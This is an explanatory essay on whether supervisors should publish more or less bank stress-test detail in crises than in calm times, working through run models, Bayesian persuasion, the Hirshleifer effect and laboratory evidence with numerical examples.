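# Whether stress tests should reveal more or less during financial crises than in calm times

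## What does a stress test reveal, and how can it reveal more or less?

A supervisory stress test is a public authority's estimate of how much capital each large bank would have left after a hypothetical severe recession, though some authorities instead check estimates that the banks make themselves. As *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (2022) recounts, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, tested the 19 largest American banks in early 2009, during the financial crisis, and the Dodd-Frank reforms that followed made such tests a regular part of bank supervision. Central banks in Europe, Brazil, China and Australia, among others, now run their own. Each must choose how much of the results to publish, and economists disagree about whether to publish more or less during a crisis. The answer depends on why a bank's creditors sometimes withdraw their money all at once, and on what a test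 result adds to what those creditors already believe.

### Capital, runs and fire sales

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, securities and cash, $90 billion of it funded by depositors and other lenders. The remaining $10 billion belongs to the shareholders and is the bank's capital. If borrowers default and the loans lose $4 billion in value, capital falls to $6 billion and the depositors lose nothing. The depositors are at risk only if losses exceed $10 billion.

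Supervisors express this cushion as a capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. In that total, cash counts as zero and an ordinary business loan counts at its full value. If the bank has $80 billion in risk-weighted assets, its ratio is 12.5 percent before the loss and about 7.5 percent after it. The most important ratio in American tests is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which counts almost entirely ordinary shares and retained profits as capital. The required minimum is 4.5 percent.

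Capital protects a bank against losses, but it does not supply cash on demand. A bank can run short of cash because its loans take years to be repaid, while much of its own borrowing can come due within days. Suppose our bank has $15 billion in cash and $50 billion in short-term funding, meaning deposits that customers can withdraw at will and overnight loans that lenders renew each morning. On most days, withdrawals and new deposits roughly cancel out. In a run, many creditors want their money at once. If they demand $30 billion in the same week, the bank is $15 billion short.

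The bank then has to sell assets quickly and cannot wait for full value. Its own selling pushes the price down further, especially when other banks are selling the same securities. This is called a fire sale. At 90 cents on the dollar, the bank sells assets worth $16.7 billion to raise the $15 billion it needs and loses $1.7 billion. At 60 cents, it has to sell $25 billion of assets and loses $10 billion, which is all of its capital, even though none of its borrowers has defaulted. A creditor who can foresee this has a good reason to withdraw before others do, even from a bank whose loans are fine.

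Asset sales also harm banks that sell nothing. *Price mediated contagion through capital ratio requirements with VWAP liquidation prices* (2019) applies its model to six large American banks under an assumed shock. Four of them did not need to sell assets. A higher required capital ratio still caused losses at all six, because heavier selling by other banks lowered the market value of what those four held.

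How often do runs hit banks that do not deserve them? Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search historical newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Runs were considerably likelier at weak banks. They also struck strong ones, especially after bad news about the economy or about other banks, but they typically ended in failure only where the bank's finances were poor. Strong banks survived by borrowing from other banks, by suspending withdrawals for a time, or by demonstrating their strength. That last remedy is the one a published stress test might supply. The finding cuts the other way too: if sound banks mostly outlive their runs, the gain from naming them is smaller than a pure panic story would suggest. (Nearly all of these runs also came before federal deposit insurance, so the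 modern equivalent involves large uninsured depositors and professional lenders more than queues in the street.)

### From scenario to result

The Federal Reserve's June 2026 test illustrates the procedure. It begins with the same scenario for every bank. The scenario, which is not a forecast, is a severe global recession over nine quarters, in which unemployment rises 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10 percent, house prices fall 30 percent, commercial property prices fall 39 percent and share prices fall 58 percent (Federal Reserve 2026).

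The supervisor next projects each bank's losses. Each of the 32 banks submits detailed data on its loans and other assets, which the supervisor runs through its own models. The Federal Reserve estimates these models for the industry as a whole, so two banks with the same portfolio get the same projected loss on it, as *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* explains. This makes the results comparable. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) put total losses at $708 billion, of which $625 billion were loan losses. Credit cards accounted for $203 billion, with 17.1 percent of balances going bad, compared with 1.5 percent for ordinary domestic mortgages.

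Banks keep earning during a recession, so the capital left at the end is more than the starting capital minus the losses. Over the nine quarters, the 32 banks would earn $719 billion after running costs, slightly more than they would lose. Their combined capital ratio started at 12.8 percent, fell to a low of 11.2 percent in the fourth quarter and recovered to 12.7 percent. The fall of 1.6 percentage points, on risk-weighted assets of about $12.6 trillion, is roughly $200 billion of capital. The fall ranged from 1.8 to 2.8 points in the tests from 2020 to 2025.

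The supervisor then compares each bank's lowest ratio with the 4.5 percent minimum. All 32 banks stayed above it, by at least two percentage points according to American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake*.

Finally, the results usually affect how much capital a bank must hold. In an ordinary year, the Federal Reserve uses a bank's projected decline in capital to set its stress capital buffer, an extra layer of required capital. A bank that dips into the buffer faces limits on dividends and share buybacks. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve voted to leave the existing buffers in place until 2027, so the June results changed no bank's requirement. Any effect they had came mostly from what outsiders learned, which makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of disclosure from that of capital requirements in this test.

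### What the supervisor can change

The most visible choice is the severity of the scenario, but it means little without the pass mark. *Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2023) gives the example of a bank that needs the same capital today whether it must keep 9 percent after one scenario or 7 percent after a harsher one. A supervisor can therefore announce a severe recession and offset its effect with a low pass mark, or with assumptions that few outsiders read. S&P Global (2026) reported that a changed assumption about how long banks would need to exit their trading positions helped limit trading losses in the June test.

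A scenario can also be more severe for one risk than for another. In Parlatore and Philippon's model, nobody, including the bank, observes how exposed a bank is to each risk. The supervisor infers these exposures from the losses that banks report under a scenario. A bank's loss is the sum, over all risks, of its exposure to each risk times the size of the shock, so the mix of shocks determines which exposures the test reveals. For example, a home lender might lose $6 billion for every 10 percent fall in house prices and $2 billion for every 10 percent fall in commercial property prices, while an office lender might lose $2 billion and $6 billion. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 scenario, house prices fell 33 percent and commercial property prices fell 30 percent. The home lender would lose $25.8 billion and the office lender $24.6 billion, so an investor could hardly tell them apart. Under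 the 2026 mix of 30 and 39 percent, the home lender would still lose $25.8 billion, but the office lender would lose $29.4 billion.

Harsher scenarios also have a drawback outside the test. In the model in *Optimal Severity of Stress-Test Scenarios* (Fischer and Kessler, 2023), banks must hold enough capital to pass, and harsher scenarios make lending lower, though steadier.

The supervisor can also choose how much detail to publish: aggregate results, a list of passes and fails, or figures for each named bank. In June 2026 an investor who saw only the aggregate low point of 11.2 percent could not have distinguished First Citizens, with a low point of 6.7 percent, from Charles Schwab, with 32.2 percent. Some of that gap was already public, since banks report their current ratios. The information added by the test is easier to see in three banks that all started at 10.6 percent. PNC's ratio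 fell to 10.3 percent, Wells Fargo's to 9.2 percent and Citizens' to 8.6 percent.

A stress test reveals less as its data get older. The results published on June 24, 2026 started from balance sheets at the end of 2025. That delay does little harm in a quiet year, but in a crisis a bank's condition can change in weeks. Regulators also choose how often to test banks. The Federal Reserve generally tests the smaller of its large banks only in even-numbered years, so 22 banks took part in 2025 and 32 in 2026. Its rules also let it test a bank more often because of risks to the economy.

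Revealing the supervisor's models can make the test results less informative. According to the Chicago Booth Review (2014), the economists Haresh Sapra and Itay Goldstein advised the Federal Reserve to keep its models secret, so that banks would not "study to the test", but to publish each bank's exposures by asset class, country and maturity. They worried that a bank that knew the models could load up on assets the models treat leniently, making a good result a less reliable sign of its true condition. The Federal Reserve (2026) has since moved towards openness, with rule changes it finalized on September 30, 2026.

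### What investors learn from a pass

In this section, a bank is sound if investors would fund it knowing its true condition, and weak if they would not. Before a stress test, investors cannot tell which banks are sound, but they have some idea of the system's average quality, meaning the share of banks that are sound. If they believe that share is 80 percent, then without further news each bank looks 80 percent likely to be sound.

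A result changes this belief according to how much likelier it is for a sound bank than for a weak one. Write *q* for the starting belief, *a* for the chance that a sound bank passes and *b* for the chance that a weak bank passes. After a pass, the probability that the bank is sound is

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

If *q* is 0.8, *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.25, the answer is 0.76 / 0.81, or about 94 percent. If every bank passes whatever its condition, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the formula equals *q*, so investors' estimate for every bank stays at 80 percent.

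Both of the properties that the dispute tends to run together are visible here. Leniency, how readily a test passes weak banks, is *b* alone. Informativeness, how far the result separates sound banks from weak ones, depends on the distance between *a* and *b*. Here are five tests of the same 100 banks, 80 of them sound:

| Test | Sound banks that pass | Weak banks that pass | Chance that a bank is sound after a pass | Chance that a bank is sound after a fail |
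|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bank passes | 80 | 20 | 80% | no bank fails |
| Nine in ten fail, whatever their condition | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Only the worst ten banks fail | 80 | 10 | 89% | 0% |
| All weak banks and 20 sound ones fail | 60 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Exactly the weak banks fail | 80 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The second test is very harsh but gives investors no information. The third is mild, since half of the weak banks pass, but any bank that fails is certain to be weak. No weak bank passes the fourth, but it reveals less than the fifth because a bank that fails may well be sound. Orlov, Zryumov and Skrzypacz (2023) find that a test of the fourth kind can be the best choice for a supervisor who can test only once, since the sound banks among those that fail limit the stigma of failing.

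A test's toughness and its transparency are easy to confuse because a supervisor who passes every bank is being as lenient as possible and also telling investors nothing about any single bank. Short of that extreme, a supervisor can make a test tougher without making it more transparent, or the reverse.

A unanimous pass needs one qualification. If investors think that the supervisor would have failed weak banks had there been any, a clean sweep is good news about the whole system, and they can raise their opinion of all the banks together. They still have no reason to prefer one bank to another. In June 2026 the word "pass" applied to all 32 banks and separated none of them. The bank-specific figures did the separating, and they would have done so under a milder scenario too, as long as it hit some banks harder than others. (A low point of 6.7 percent does not make First Citizens a weak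 bank. It makes it one that would have less to spare than its peers in this particular recession.)

There are two opposing views on what a supervisor should do with these choices in a crisis. Pierre Chaigneau, a finance professor, argues in the Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests* that supervisors should withhold bank-specific results in good times and publish them once the system is in serious trouble, so that creditors stop running on the good banks along with the bad. *Optimal Stress Tests and Liquidation Cost* (2020) gives one version of the other view, that a supervisor should blur or soften the result when forced sales are most costly, because failing many banks at once would trigger those sales and cut lending.

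## Why might publishing results stop a run in a crisis but start one in calm times?

Chaigneau's advice to name banks only in a crisis rests on a model from *Transparency in the Financial System* (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2015). In the model, banks of differing quality fund long-term assets with short-term borrowing. A shock to the economy changes the share of sound banks. Everyone can see that share, but only the supervisor can see which banks are sound. A bank cannot prove its quality by claiming to be sound, because a weak bank would claim the same. So the supervisor has to decide whether to publish each bank's quality or say nothing.

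Suppose each bank holds $100 million of its creditors' money. If every creditor stays until the assets mature, a sound bank earns 11 percent and a weak bank earns 1 percent. A creditor who leaves early gets only the original money back. Early withdrawals force asset sales, which reduce the return on staying by 7 percentage points if half the creditors leave and by 14 if all of them do. These illustrative figures fit the equations in a working paper of the same title, Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta (2012).

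In this model, even a weak bank would earn 1 percent if its creditors did not run, so it is worth keeping open and every run wastes some value.

### Where the tipping point comes from

If a bank has an expected return of 9 percent, a creditor who stays earns 9 percent when nobody else withdraws, but loses 5 percent (9 minus 14) when everybody else does. Each creditor is better off staying if the others stay and leaving if they leave, so calm and panic are both self-fulfilling. Older models of bank runs allow both outcomes but don't determine which will happen, so they can't be used to predict whether publishing a test result makes a run more likely.

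Bouvard and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called global games. They assume that creditors don't know the banking system's underlying return exactly, and that each has a slightly different private estimate of it. Whatever the others do, a creditor withdraws if its estimate is below zero and stays if its estimate is above 14 percent. Creditors just above zero know that some others have estimates below zero and will leave, so they leave too, and so do the creditors just above them. The same reasoning works downwards from 14 percent, with creditors staying because those above them will stay. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, below which creditors withdraw and above which they stay.

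A creditor at the cut-off cannot tell whether most other creditors' estimates are higher or lower than their own, so they expect about half of the others to withdraw. Those withdrawals would cost 7 percentage points, so staying is worthwhile only if the bank's expected return is at least 7 percent. As the private estimates become very precise, nearly all creditors fund a bank with an expected return of 7 percent or more and run on a bank with a lower one.

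The method works only if creditors' private estimates are much more precise than the information they share. Otherwise, both outcomes become possible again. This condition is awkward for a theory of public announcements, and Bouvard and colleagues acknowledge earlier work by Jean-Charles Rochet and Xavier Vives in which public information destabilises banks by reviving the self-fulfilling panic. The Bouvard model avoids this problem because the supervisor announces how banks compare with one another, while the private estimates concern the return common to all banks.

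Creditors withdraw all their funding from a bank if they expect it to return less than the 7 percent cut-off, and none if they expect more. If a sound bank's expected return is 11 percent and a weak bank's is 1 percent, but creditors cannot tell them apart and expect 9 percent from each, the weak bank keeps funding it would otherwise lose and the sound bank loses none. But if the average expected return across banks drops below 7 percent, the sound bank fails along with the weak one.

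### One hundred banks, with and without a list

If a bank is sound with probability *q*, its expected return is 11*q* + 1(1 − *q*) percent, which reaches 7 when *q* is 0.6. Creditors therefore fund a bank only if they think it is at least 60 percent likely to be sound.

In an example with 100 banks, 80 are sound in calm times. If the supervisor publishes nothing, creditors are confident enough in every bank to keep funding all 100. If it publishes a full list of sound and weak banks, the 20 weak ones lose their funding. In a crisis, only 50 banks are sound. Without a list, creditors see an even chance that any given bank is weak, so they run on all 100. Publishing the full list saves the 50 sound banks.

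| Sound banks out of 100 | Expected return when creditors cannot tell banks apart | Banks funded under silence | Banks funded under a full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9.0% | 100 | 80 |
| 65 | 7.5% | 100 | 65 |
| 60 | 7.0% | 100 | 60 |
| 59 | 6.9% | 0 | 59 |
| 50 | 6.0% | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0 | 20 |

The rule that follows is to publish the full list when fewer than 60 percent of banks are sound, and otherwise to stay silent. In general, if a sound bank returns *s*, a weak bank returns *w*, and a complete withdrawal costs *c*, the threshold is

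*q*\* = (*c*/2 − *w*) / (*s* − *w*).

Creditors can believe the list because they already know how many banks are sound. A supervisor who labeled a weak bank sound would also have to label a sound bank weak to keep the total right, and would then lose the sound bank instead of the weak one.

The threshold rises with the cost of withdrawals. If a complete withdrawal costs 16 points instead of 14, creditors need to be 70 percent sure that a bank is sound before they will stay. A regulator that could have stayed quiet about a system with 65 sound banks now needs to publish a list. The rival view, by contrast, treats costly forced sales as a reason to reveal less. Bouvard and colleagues worry that creditors will abandon banks they cannot judge, while their opponents worry about what happens to the banks that fail the test.

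The threshold moves the other way when banks are more liquid. If banks can sell their assets at little loss, creditors have less to fear from one another, and the supervisor can withhold results in worse conditions. But no single bank has much reason to hold more liquid assets. They earn less, and in the 2012 version they give a bank little protection if its creditors cannot see how liquid it is.

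The model's prediction matches a European argument from 2010 that Bouvard and colleagues cite. The Spanish authorities wanted to publish stress test results, while Germany, whose economy was in better shape, was reluctant. Spain may also have wanted to publish simply because it thought its banks were better than their reputation, and its authorities did argue that investors were too gloomy about them. The Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo came closer to the model's reasoning in a speech that year. He credited publication with helping to restore confidence during the crisis, but warned that in normal times revealing some banks' capital needs "might be unnecessarily destabilizing".

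The model leaves out the insurance that banks provide one another against risks such as currency movements. Withholding results in calm times may also protect this insurance. In the Smith School of Business article, Chaigneau compares it with home insurance, which nobody could buy if everyone knew whose house was going to burn down.

### When creditors do not know how bad things are

In the case described so far, creditors know the share of sound banks. In the main case Bouvard and colleagues study, the supervisor has private information about that share, and creditors have only a rough idea of it. Creditors expect the supervisor to publish each bank's results in bad times, so they take it as good news when it doesn't. This tempts the supervisor to stay silent for too long.

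If the supervisor can also publish credible aggregate results without naming any bank, the rule gains a middle step. The supervisor publishes only aggregate results after a moderate shock and adds bank-specific results after a large one.

Suppose that 65 of the 100 banks are sound, but creditors have watched unemployment climb and fear that only 55 are. They would then run on every bank. The supervisor can stop them by publishing the true number, which is above the 60 percent threshold, and the 35 weak banks stay anonymous and funded. If only 50 banks are sound, publishing the total would confirm the creditors' fears, so the supervisor has to identify the sound banks.

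Supervisors publish for different reasons at each step. They tend to publish aggregate results because a supervisor with better news than creditors expect wants to prove it. Once supervisors with good totals publish them, creditors assume that a missing total is a bad one, so supervisors with middling totals want to publish too. Economists call this unravelling. There is no similar pressure to publish bank-specific results, which the supervisor publishes because the average has become too low to protect any bank.

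Bouvard and colleagues consider the graded rule consistent with how American stress test disclosure changed between 2009 and 2011. Under this rule, "more disclosure in a crisis" covers two quite different policies, and a supervisor who publishes only a system-wide figure in a mild downturn is following the theory.

### Banks that must refinance again and again

In the model above, creditors decide only once, so it misses how one round of refinancing affects the next. *Disclosures, Rollover Risk, and Debt Runs* (Carré, 2019) studies a single bank that has to replace all its short-term debt every period until its asset pays off, at a date nobody knows in advance. The asset can be in a good or a bad state and may switch between them. Each period the supervisor observes the state with a fixed probability, which is lower for more opaque banks. The bank starts with enough debt that creditors will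 stop lending to it if they learn that its asset is in the bad state.

A bank that has to refinance repeatedly pays a higher interest rate if the supervisor checks its condition often and always reports it, because a bad report could make the bank collapse before it repays the lender. The bank's debt then grows faster and may eventually exceed what any new lender will refinance. An opaque bank borrows more cheaply in good times because bad news is unlikely to come out before the loan falls due.

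Publishing also matters because creditors' information goes out of date. In Carré's baseline, an asset in the good state has a 3 percent chance per period of turning bad, and one in the bad state has a 3 percent chance of recovering. After a good report, creditors are certain that the asset is good. If the supervisor then learns nothing new, and creditors know it is hiding nothing, their confidence falls to about 77 percent after ten periods and 65 percent after twenty. Meanwhile, debt keeps growing. With no reports at all, creditors refuse to lend if the asset has not paid off by a certain date, even if it has been in the good state throughout. Interest rates can stay low almost until that date because each lender expects to be repaid before then, so low rates are poor evidence that withholding reports is working.

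Carré compares a fully opaque bank with a fully transparent one across a grid of 10,000 combinations of assumptions. Opacity lowers the likelihood of a run only when fundamentals are strong, meaning that the asset rarely turns bad, pays off soon or keeps most of its value in a forced sale, or that the bank starts with little debt. In weaker conditions transparency does better. This is the same direction as in the 100-bank example, but Carré gets there with only one bank, and so without any pooling of sound banks with weak ones. The agreement is worth more for that. (The price of having only one bank is that the model cannot say anything about one bank's creditors taking fright at another's results.)

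Carré also finds that fewer runs can do more damage. In one set of simulations, where the supervisor must report whatever it sees, the probability of a run rises from 12.9 percent when the supervisor observes the bank in one period out of five to 15.1 percent when it observes the bank in every period. Yet the expected value left for the bank's owners also rises slightly, from 44.3 to 44.7, on an asset that pays 100 if it is good when it matures. This is because runs under transparency fall on banks in the bad state, while under opacity creditors can run on a healthy bank. The gain is small, and it depends on Carré's assumption that a forced sale destroys a fixed proportion of an asset's value, so that closing a good bank wastes more than closing a bad one.

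Suppose that a supervisor of the 100 banks has to choose one policy for nine calm years and one crisis year, and that the system starts afresh each year. If the supervisor publishes a full list every year, 20 banks lose their funding in each calm year and 50 in the crisis, which makes 230 losses in all. If it never publishes, all 100 banks lose their funding at once in the crisis. By this count, permanent silence leads to less than half as many losses. Bouvard and colleagues describe the same trade-off between frequent small runs and rare large ones.

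Silence costs more money than publishing the list. The 230 banks lost under publication are all weak and would have earned $1 million each, so publishing costs $230 million. The 100 banks lost in the silent crisis include 50 weak ones and 50 sound ones that would have earned $11 million each, so silence costs $600 million. Publishing would cost more than silence if a weak bank would have earned more than about $3 million, provided creditors still want 60 percent confidence. The threshold rule is attractive because a supervisor who can switch policies as conditions change loses only $50 million.

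### Would real depositors behave like this?

In *Should regulators always be transparent?*, Chakravarty, Choo and colleagues (2021) tested this question in an experiment with 304 students in a German laboratory. Each student shared a bank with one other depositor and chose whether to withdraw early or late. The bank collapsed if either withdrew early, but if both waited, the payoff depended on the bank's quality, which could take eleven values. These values ranged from 0 to 500 when the outlook was weak and from 300 to 800 when it was strong, compared with a deposit of 400. Some students learned the bank's actual quality before deciding, while others knew only the outlook.

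With a weak outlook and no disclosure, students withdrew early 95 percent of the time. Disclosure lowered that to about 78 percent, averaging the published rates over the eleven equally likely qualities. With a strong outlook, disclosure raised early withdrawals from 30 percent to about 34 percent. Both effects are statistically significant and in the direction Bouvard and colleagues predict, although the experiment leaves out the private estimates their mathematics relies on. The drop in bad times was roughly four times the rise in good times. That ratio is not a reliable general estimate, because it depends on the payoffs the experimenters chose, but it gives no support to the idea that withholding results in bad times and disclosing them in good times are equally serious errors.

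### What if creditors of sound banks panic too?

The 100-bank example assumes that creditors of the 50 sound banks read the list and stay calm. They might instead see 50 banks collapsing and withdraw their money. Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan (2014), in *An experiment on the causes of bank run contagions*, tested something close to this with two banks of ten depositors each. Depositors at the second bank saw how many people had withdrawn from the first, but not how easily their own bank could raise cash. Withdrawals at the first bank led to withdrawals at the second even when the two banks' conditions were unrelated, though the effect was weaker than when they were linked. A rise in withdrawals at the first bank could set off a run at the second, while a fall did less to reassure depositors there.

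*Understanding Bank-Run Contagion* reports the opposite result, that withdrawals at one bank spread to another only when depositors could learn something from them about the second bank's condition. Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan, discussing an early version, note that its experiment had two depositors per bank while theirs had ten, and that it varied the return on long-term assets while theirs varied what the assets would fetch in a quick sale. They suspect that pure panic is driven by fears that a bank will run short of cash.

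The frightened depositors in the 2014 experiment did not know their own bank's condition, which a full list would show. So the result is stronger evidence against publishing a list that creditors distrust, or that is months out of date, than against a credible and recent one.

Even a serious panic need not make silence the better choice. Suppose that creditors abandon 30 of the 50 sound banks after the list comes out. The list still saves 20, whereas silence saves none if it fails to prevent a run. Measured by earnings, a list that works perfectly preserves $550 million, and silence that holds preserves $600 million, so the supervisor should gamble on silence only if it is at least 92 percent likely to hold. If creditors abandon the 30 sound banks despite the list, that threshold drops to about 37 percent. Panic therefore matters a great deal early in a crisis, when nobody is sure that creditors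 will run.

The objection about fire sales is harder to answer, because the model assumes that banks do not affect one another, while in practice 50 weak banks selling assets at once would hurt the sound ones too. In the model, a sound bank's return can fall from 11 to 7 percent before its creditors leave. If it falls further, publishing the list no longer saves any bank. Bouvard and colleagues accept that disclosure is irrelevant if creditors run even on banks they know to be sound. They set this case aside because the heated debate about transparency suggests that disclosure does matter. That reasoning is weak, since people can argue fiercely over a policy that has no effect. A better defence is that if the supervisor stays silent during a general run, all 100 banks will be selling instead of 50.

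### What if naming a bank destroys something worth keeping?

This objection is correct in calm times, and it is the only reason in the model for withholding results. The 20 weak banks would have earned money if the supervisor had not named them. In a crisis, naming the weak banks does no additional harm because they lose their funding either way, again assuming that silence would not have prevented a run.

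The loss may well be larger than $1 million a bank. *Bank instability* (2022) describes a laboratory study in which more precise disclosure helped banks with strong fundamentals and harmed solvent banks with weaker ones. Large banks also spread their money over many kinds of assets, so even a weak one owns plenty of good assets that a run would break up. If a weak bank would have earned $5 million, and creditors still wanted 60 percent confidence, the supervisor in the crisis should prefer silence if it is at least about 69 percent likely to prevent a run. However, the model assumes that no weak bank loses money every year it stays open. Some do, and a run on them would be no loss.

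A supervisor could try to limit the damage by naming only some of the weak banks. It could also keep the banks it names from failing. Chaigneau says that disclosure relieves the healthiest banks by putting pressure on the weakest, and that the supervisor should therefore be ready to step in afterwards with a credible programme for raising private capital or with government assurances to creditors.

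## Why might the best crisis test hide part of what it finds?

Naming only some of the weak banks can work because creditors do not need certainty. In the example of 100 banks, they fund any bank that is at least 60 percent likely to be sound. If only 50 are sound and the supervisor publishes a full list, creditors fund only those 50. The supervisor could instead publish a pass list of all 50 sound banks and 33 of the weak ones, without saying which are which. Each bank on that list is about 60 percent likely to be sound, so creditors keep funding all 83.

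The list works even if creditors know exactly how the supervisor put it together, so the supervisor does not have to fool anyone. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion.

### A prosecutor and a judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate the idea with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and everyone knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. Without evidence, the judge acquits them all. If the prosecutor's investigations always uncover the truth, the judge convicts 30 percent.

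The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones then look guilty. When the judge sees incriminating evidence, she puts the chance of guilt at 50 percent and convicts. She convicts 60 people even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Ignoring the evidence would not help her, because she would then acquit 30 guilty people instead of convicting 30 innocent ones.

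The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts once she is 50 percent confident of guilt, and more confidence than that doesn't change her decision. Evidence that completely clears a defendant doesn't hurt the prosecutor either, since the judge would have acquitted that person anyway. Similarly, leaving the 17 weak banks off the pass list makes creditors sure that those banks are weak, but creditors would have run on them even if no results had been published.

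Persuasion helps a regulator only if creditors would otherwise do something it doesn't want. In calm times creditors already fund every bank, so the theory is consistent with the advice to stay silent. The two differ only on what to publish in a crisis.

This depends on commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses the investigation before knowing what it will find, and must by law report the outcome honestly. A prosecutor who could hide unhelpful results would be much less able to persuade the judge.

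### How long can the pass list be?

If every sound bank passes, the longest list that creditors will accept is

length of pass list = number of sound banks / 0.6.

Every three sound banks can carry two weak ones. The table rounds down to whole banks.

| Sound banks out of 100 | Weak banks that can join them | Banks funded | Share of weak banks that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 39 | 98 | 95% |
| 50 | 33 | 83 | 66% |
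| 40 | 26 | 66 | 43% |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| 20 | 13 | 33 | 16% |

As the crisis deepens, there are more weak banks and the list of passing banks has room for fewer of them, so the supervisor has to be more selective. Suppose a supervisor passed two in three weak banks when 50 of 100 banks were sound, and kept that standard when only 30 were. The list would then have 77 banks, of which 39 percent would be sound, and creditors would run on all of them, including the 30 sound banks that full disclosure would have saved.

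Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017), in *Runs versus Lemons*, measure how much a test reveals by the variance it produces in creditors' beliefs about individual banks, as a share of the variance a full list would produce. By that measure, the best list reveals 20 percent as much as a full list when 50 banks are sound, 43 percent when 30 are and 50 percent when 20 are. So the supervisor reveals more as conditions worsen, but never reveals everything.

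In the 50-bank crisis, the pass list preserves $583 million of earnings, compared with $550 million under a full list, a gain of $33 million. The gain would be $165 million if weak banks would have earned $5 million each instead of $1 million and creditors still wanted 60 percent confidence. Even that is much less than the $550 million that a full list saves compared with a general run. The pass list also leaves 17 banks selling assets in a hurry, instead of 50 under a full list, which matters if forced sales hurt the banks that pass.

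However, the longest possible list is fragile because creditors are barely willing to fund the banks on it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the best persuasion generally leaves the audience only just persuaded. If one of the 50 sound banks goes bad the week after publication, only 49 of the 83 banks listed are sound, or 59 percent, and creditors run on all of them. If the test had disclosed every bank's result, the same bad news would have hurt one bank.

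Supervisors also rarely know the share of sound banks before they design a test. If a supervisor expects 50 sound banks and so passes two-thirds of the weak ones, but only 45 banks are sound, the list of passing banks will be only 55 percent sound. Passing half of the weak banks is safer. In that case, 75 banks pass if 50 are sound, and creditors would still accept the list if only 43 were. Passing eight fewer weak banks seems reasonable in exchange for that margin.

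### How disclosure destroys insurance

So far all weak banks have been equally weak, so it did not matter which 33 joined the list. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, allow for degrees of weakness and give banks a different reason to want to be grouped with others. Each bank in their model owns an asset whose value depends partly on factors the supervisor can forecast and partly on luck. A bank suffers an extra loss if it ends up with less cash than some critical amount, perhaps because it then cannot repay a debt or has to abandon a profitable project. To avoid this risk, it can sell the asset now for a known amount of cash. Buyers who cannot tell banks apart pay the average value of their assets.

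Suppose four banks each need $100 million. The supervisor forecasts that their assets are worth $120 million, $120 million, $90 million and $80 million. If it publishes nothing, buyers offer the average of $102.5 million, and all four banks sell and are safe. If it publishes the forecasts, the two strong banks sell for $120 million, but nobody will pay the other two $100 million. Those two keep their assets and are safe only if the assets turn out to be worth at least $100 million.

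Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who pointed out in 1971 that public information can make people worse off by removing their chance to insure. While nobody knows which banks are weak, all banks can protect themselves by selling at the average price. Once the weak banks are identified, they lose this protection, even though they need it most.

If a crisis cuts the value of one strong bank's asset to $90 million, the average falls to $95 million and the market breaks down. No bank sells at that price, because selling would guarantee a shortfall, while keeping the asset leaves some chance of avoiding one. If the supervisor publishes everything, only the bank with the $120 million asset can sell for enough to avoid a shortfall. The supervisor does better by giving the same high score to that bank and to weaker banks whose shortfalls total no more than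 $20 million. Buyers then pay $100 million for any asset in the group.

In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein and Leitner (2015) stated without qualification that the supervisor should disclose nothing in normal times and disclose partially in bad times. The mechanism also works without outside buyers if banks insure one another directly, provided that good and bad luck cancel out within each group.

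### Which weak banks should pass?

The strong bank's spare $20 million can cover either the two banks worth $90 million each or the one worth $80 million. Whether it is better to help the two and draw a simple line below them depends on how likely each bank would be to fall short on its own.

Suppose first that luck follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of $20 million. A bank worth $90 million has a 69 percent chance of ending up below $100 million, and the bank worth $80 million has an 84 percent chance. Covering the two better banks prevents 1.38 shortfalls on average, compared with 0.84 for covering the weakest, so the simple cutoff is best.

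But suppose that each asset usually does slightly better than forecast and occasionally much worse, gaining $12 million 80 percent of the time and losing $48 million the other 20 percent. The banks worth $90 million now fall short only 20 percent of the time, while the bank worth $80 million always does. Putting the $80 million bank in the high-score group prevents one shortfall, while putting both $90 million banks there prevents only 0.4 on average. The best high-score group therefore contains the strongest and weakest banks and leaves out the two in the middle.

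Goldstein and Leitner's general rule is to rank weak banks by the chance of a shortfall divided by the cost of covering it. A cutoff is best if this ratio rises with a bank's quality, as it does when luck is normally or uniformly distributed. It can also be best if better banks have more valuable projects to protect. But a loan book usually pays roughly what borrowers promised and occasionally loses a great deal, so a cutoff may not be best for real banks. Few supervisors could defend a test that passed the weakest bank and failed two better ones, so they would probably use a cutoff anyway and accept a somewhat worse result.

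### Banks that know their own quality

In these examples, the strong bank sells an asset worth $120 million for $100 million. It has no reason to object if it knows no more than the buyers do, but if it knows its own quality, it will compare the offer with the value of keeping the asset.

Suppose a shortfall costs a bank another $50 million in lost future income, and luck is normal again. The strong bank has a 16 percent chance of a shortfall, so it would give up about $8 million to avoid the risk and will not sell for less than about $112 million. This changes the calm-times result. With two strong banks in the group of four, the average was $102.5 million, which is above the critical amount, but both strong banks would refuse that price. Once they leave, no strong banks remain to raise the average for the weaker two. Revealing nothing in calm times is therefore enough only if the average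 reaches the lowest price that the strongest bank would accept. That price falls as shortfalls become more costly. If a shortfall cost the bank $126 million or more, it would accept $100 million.

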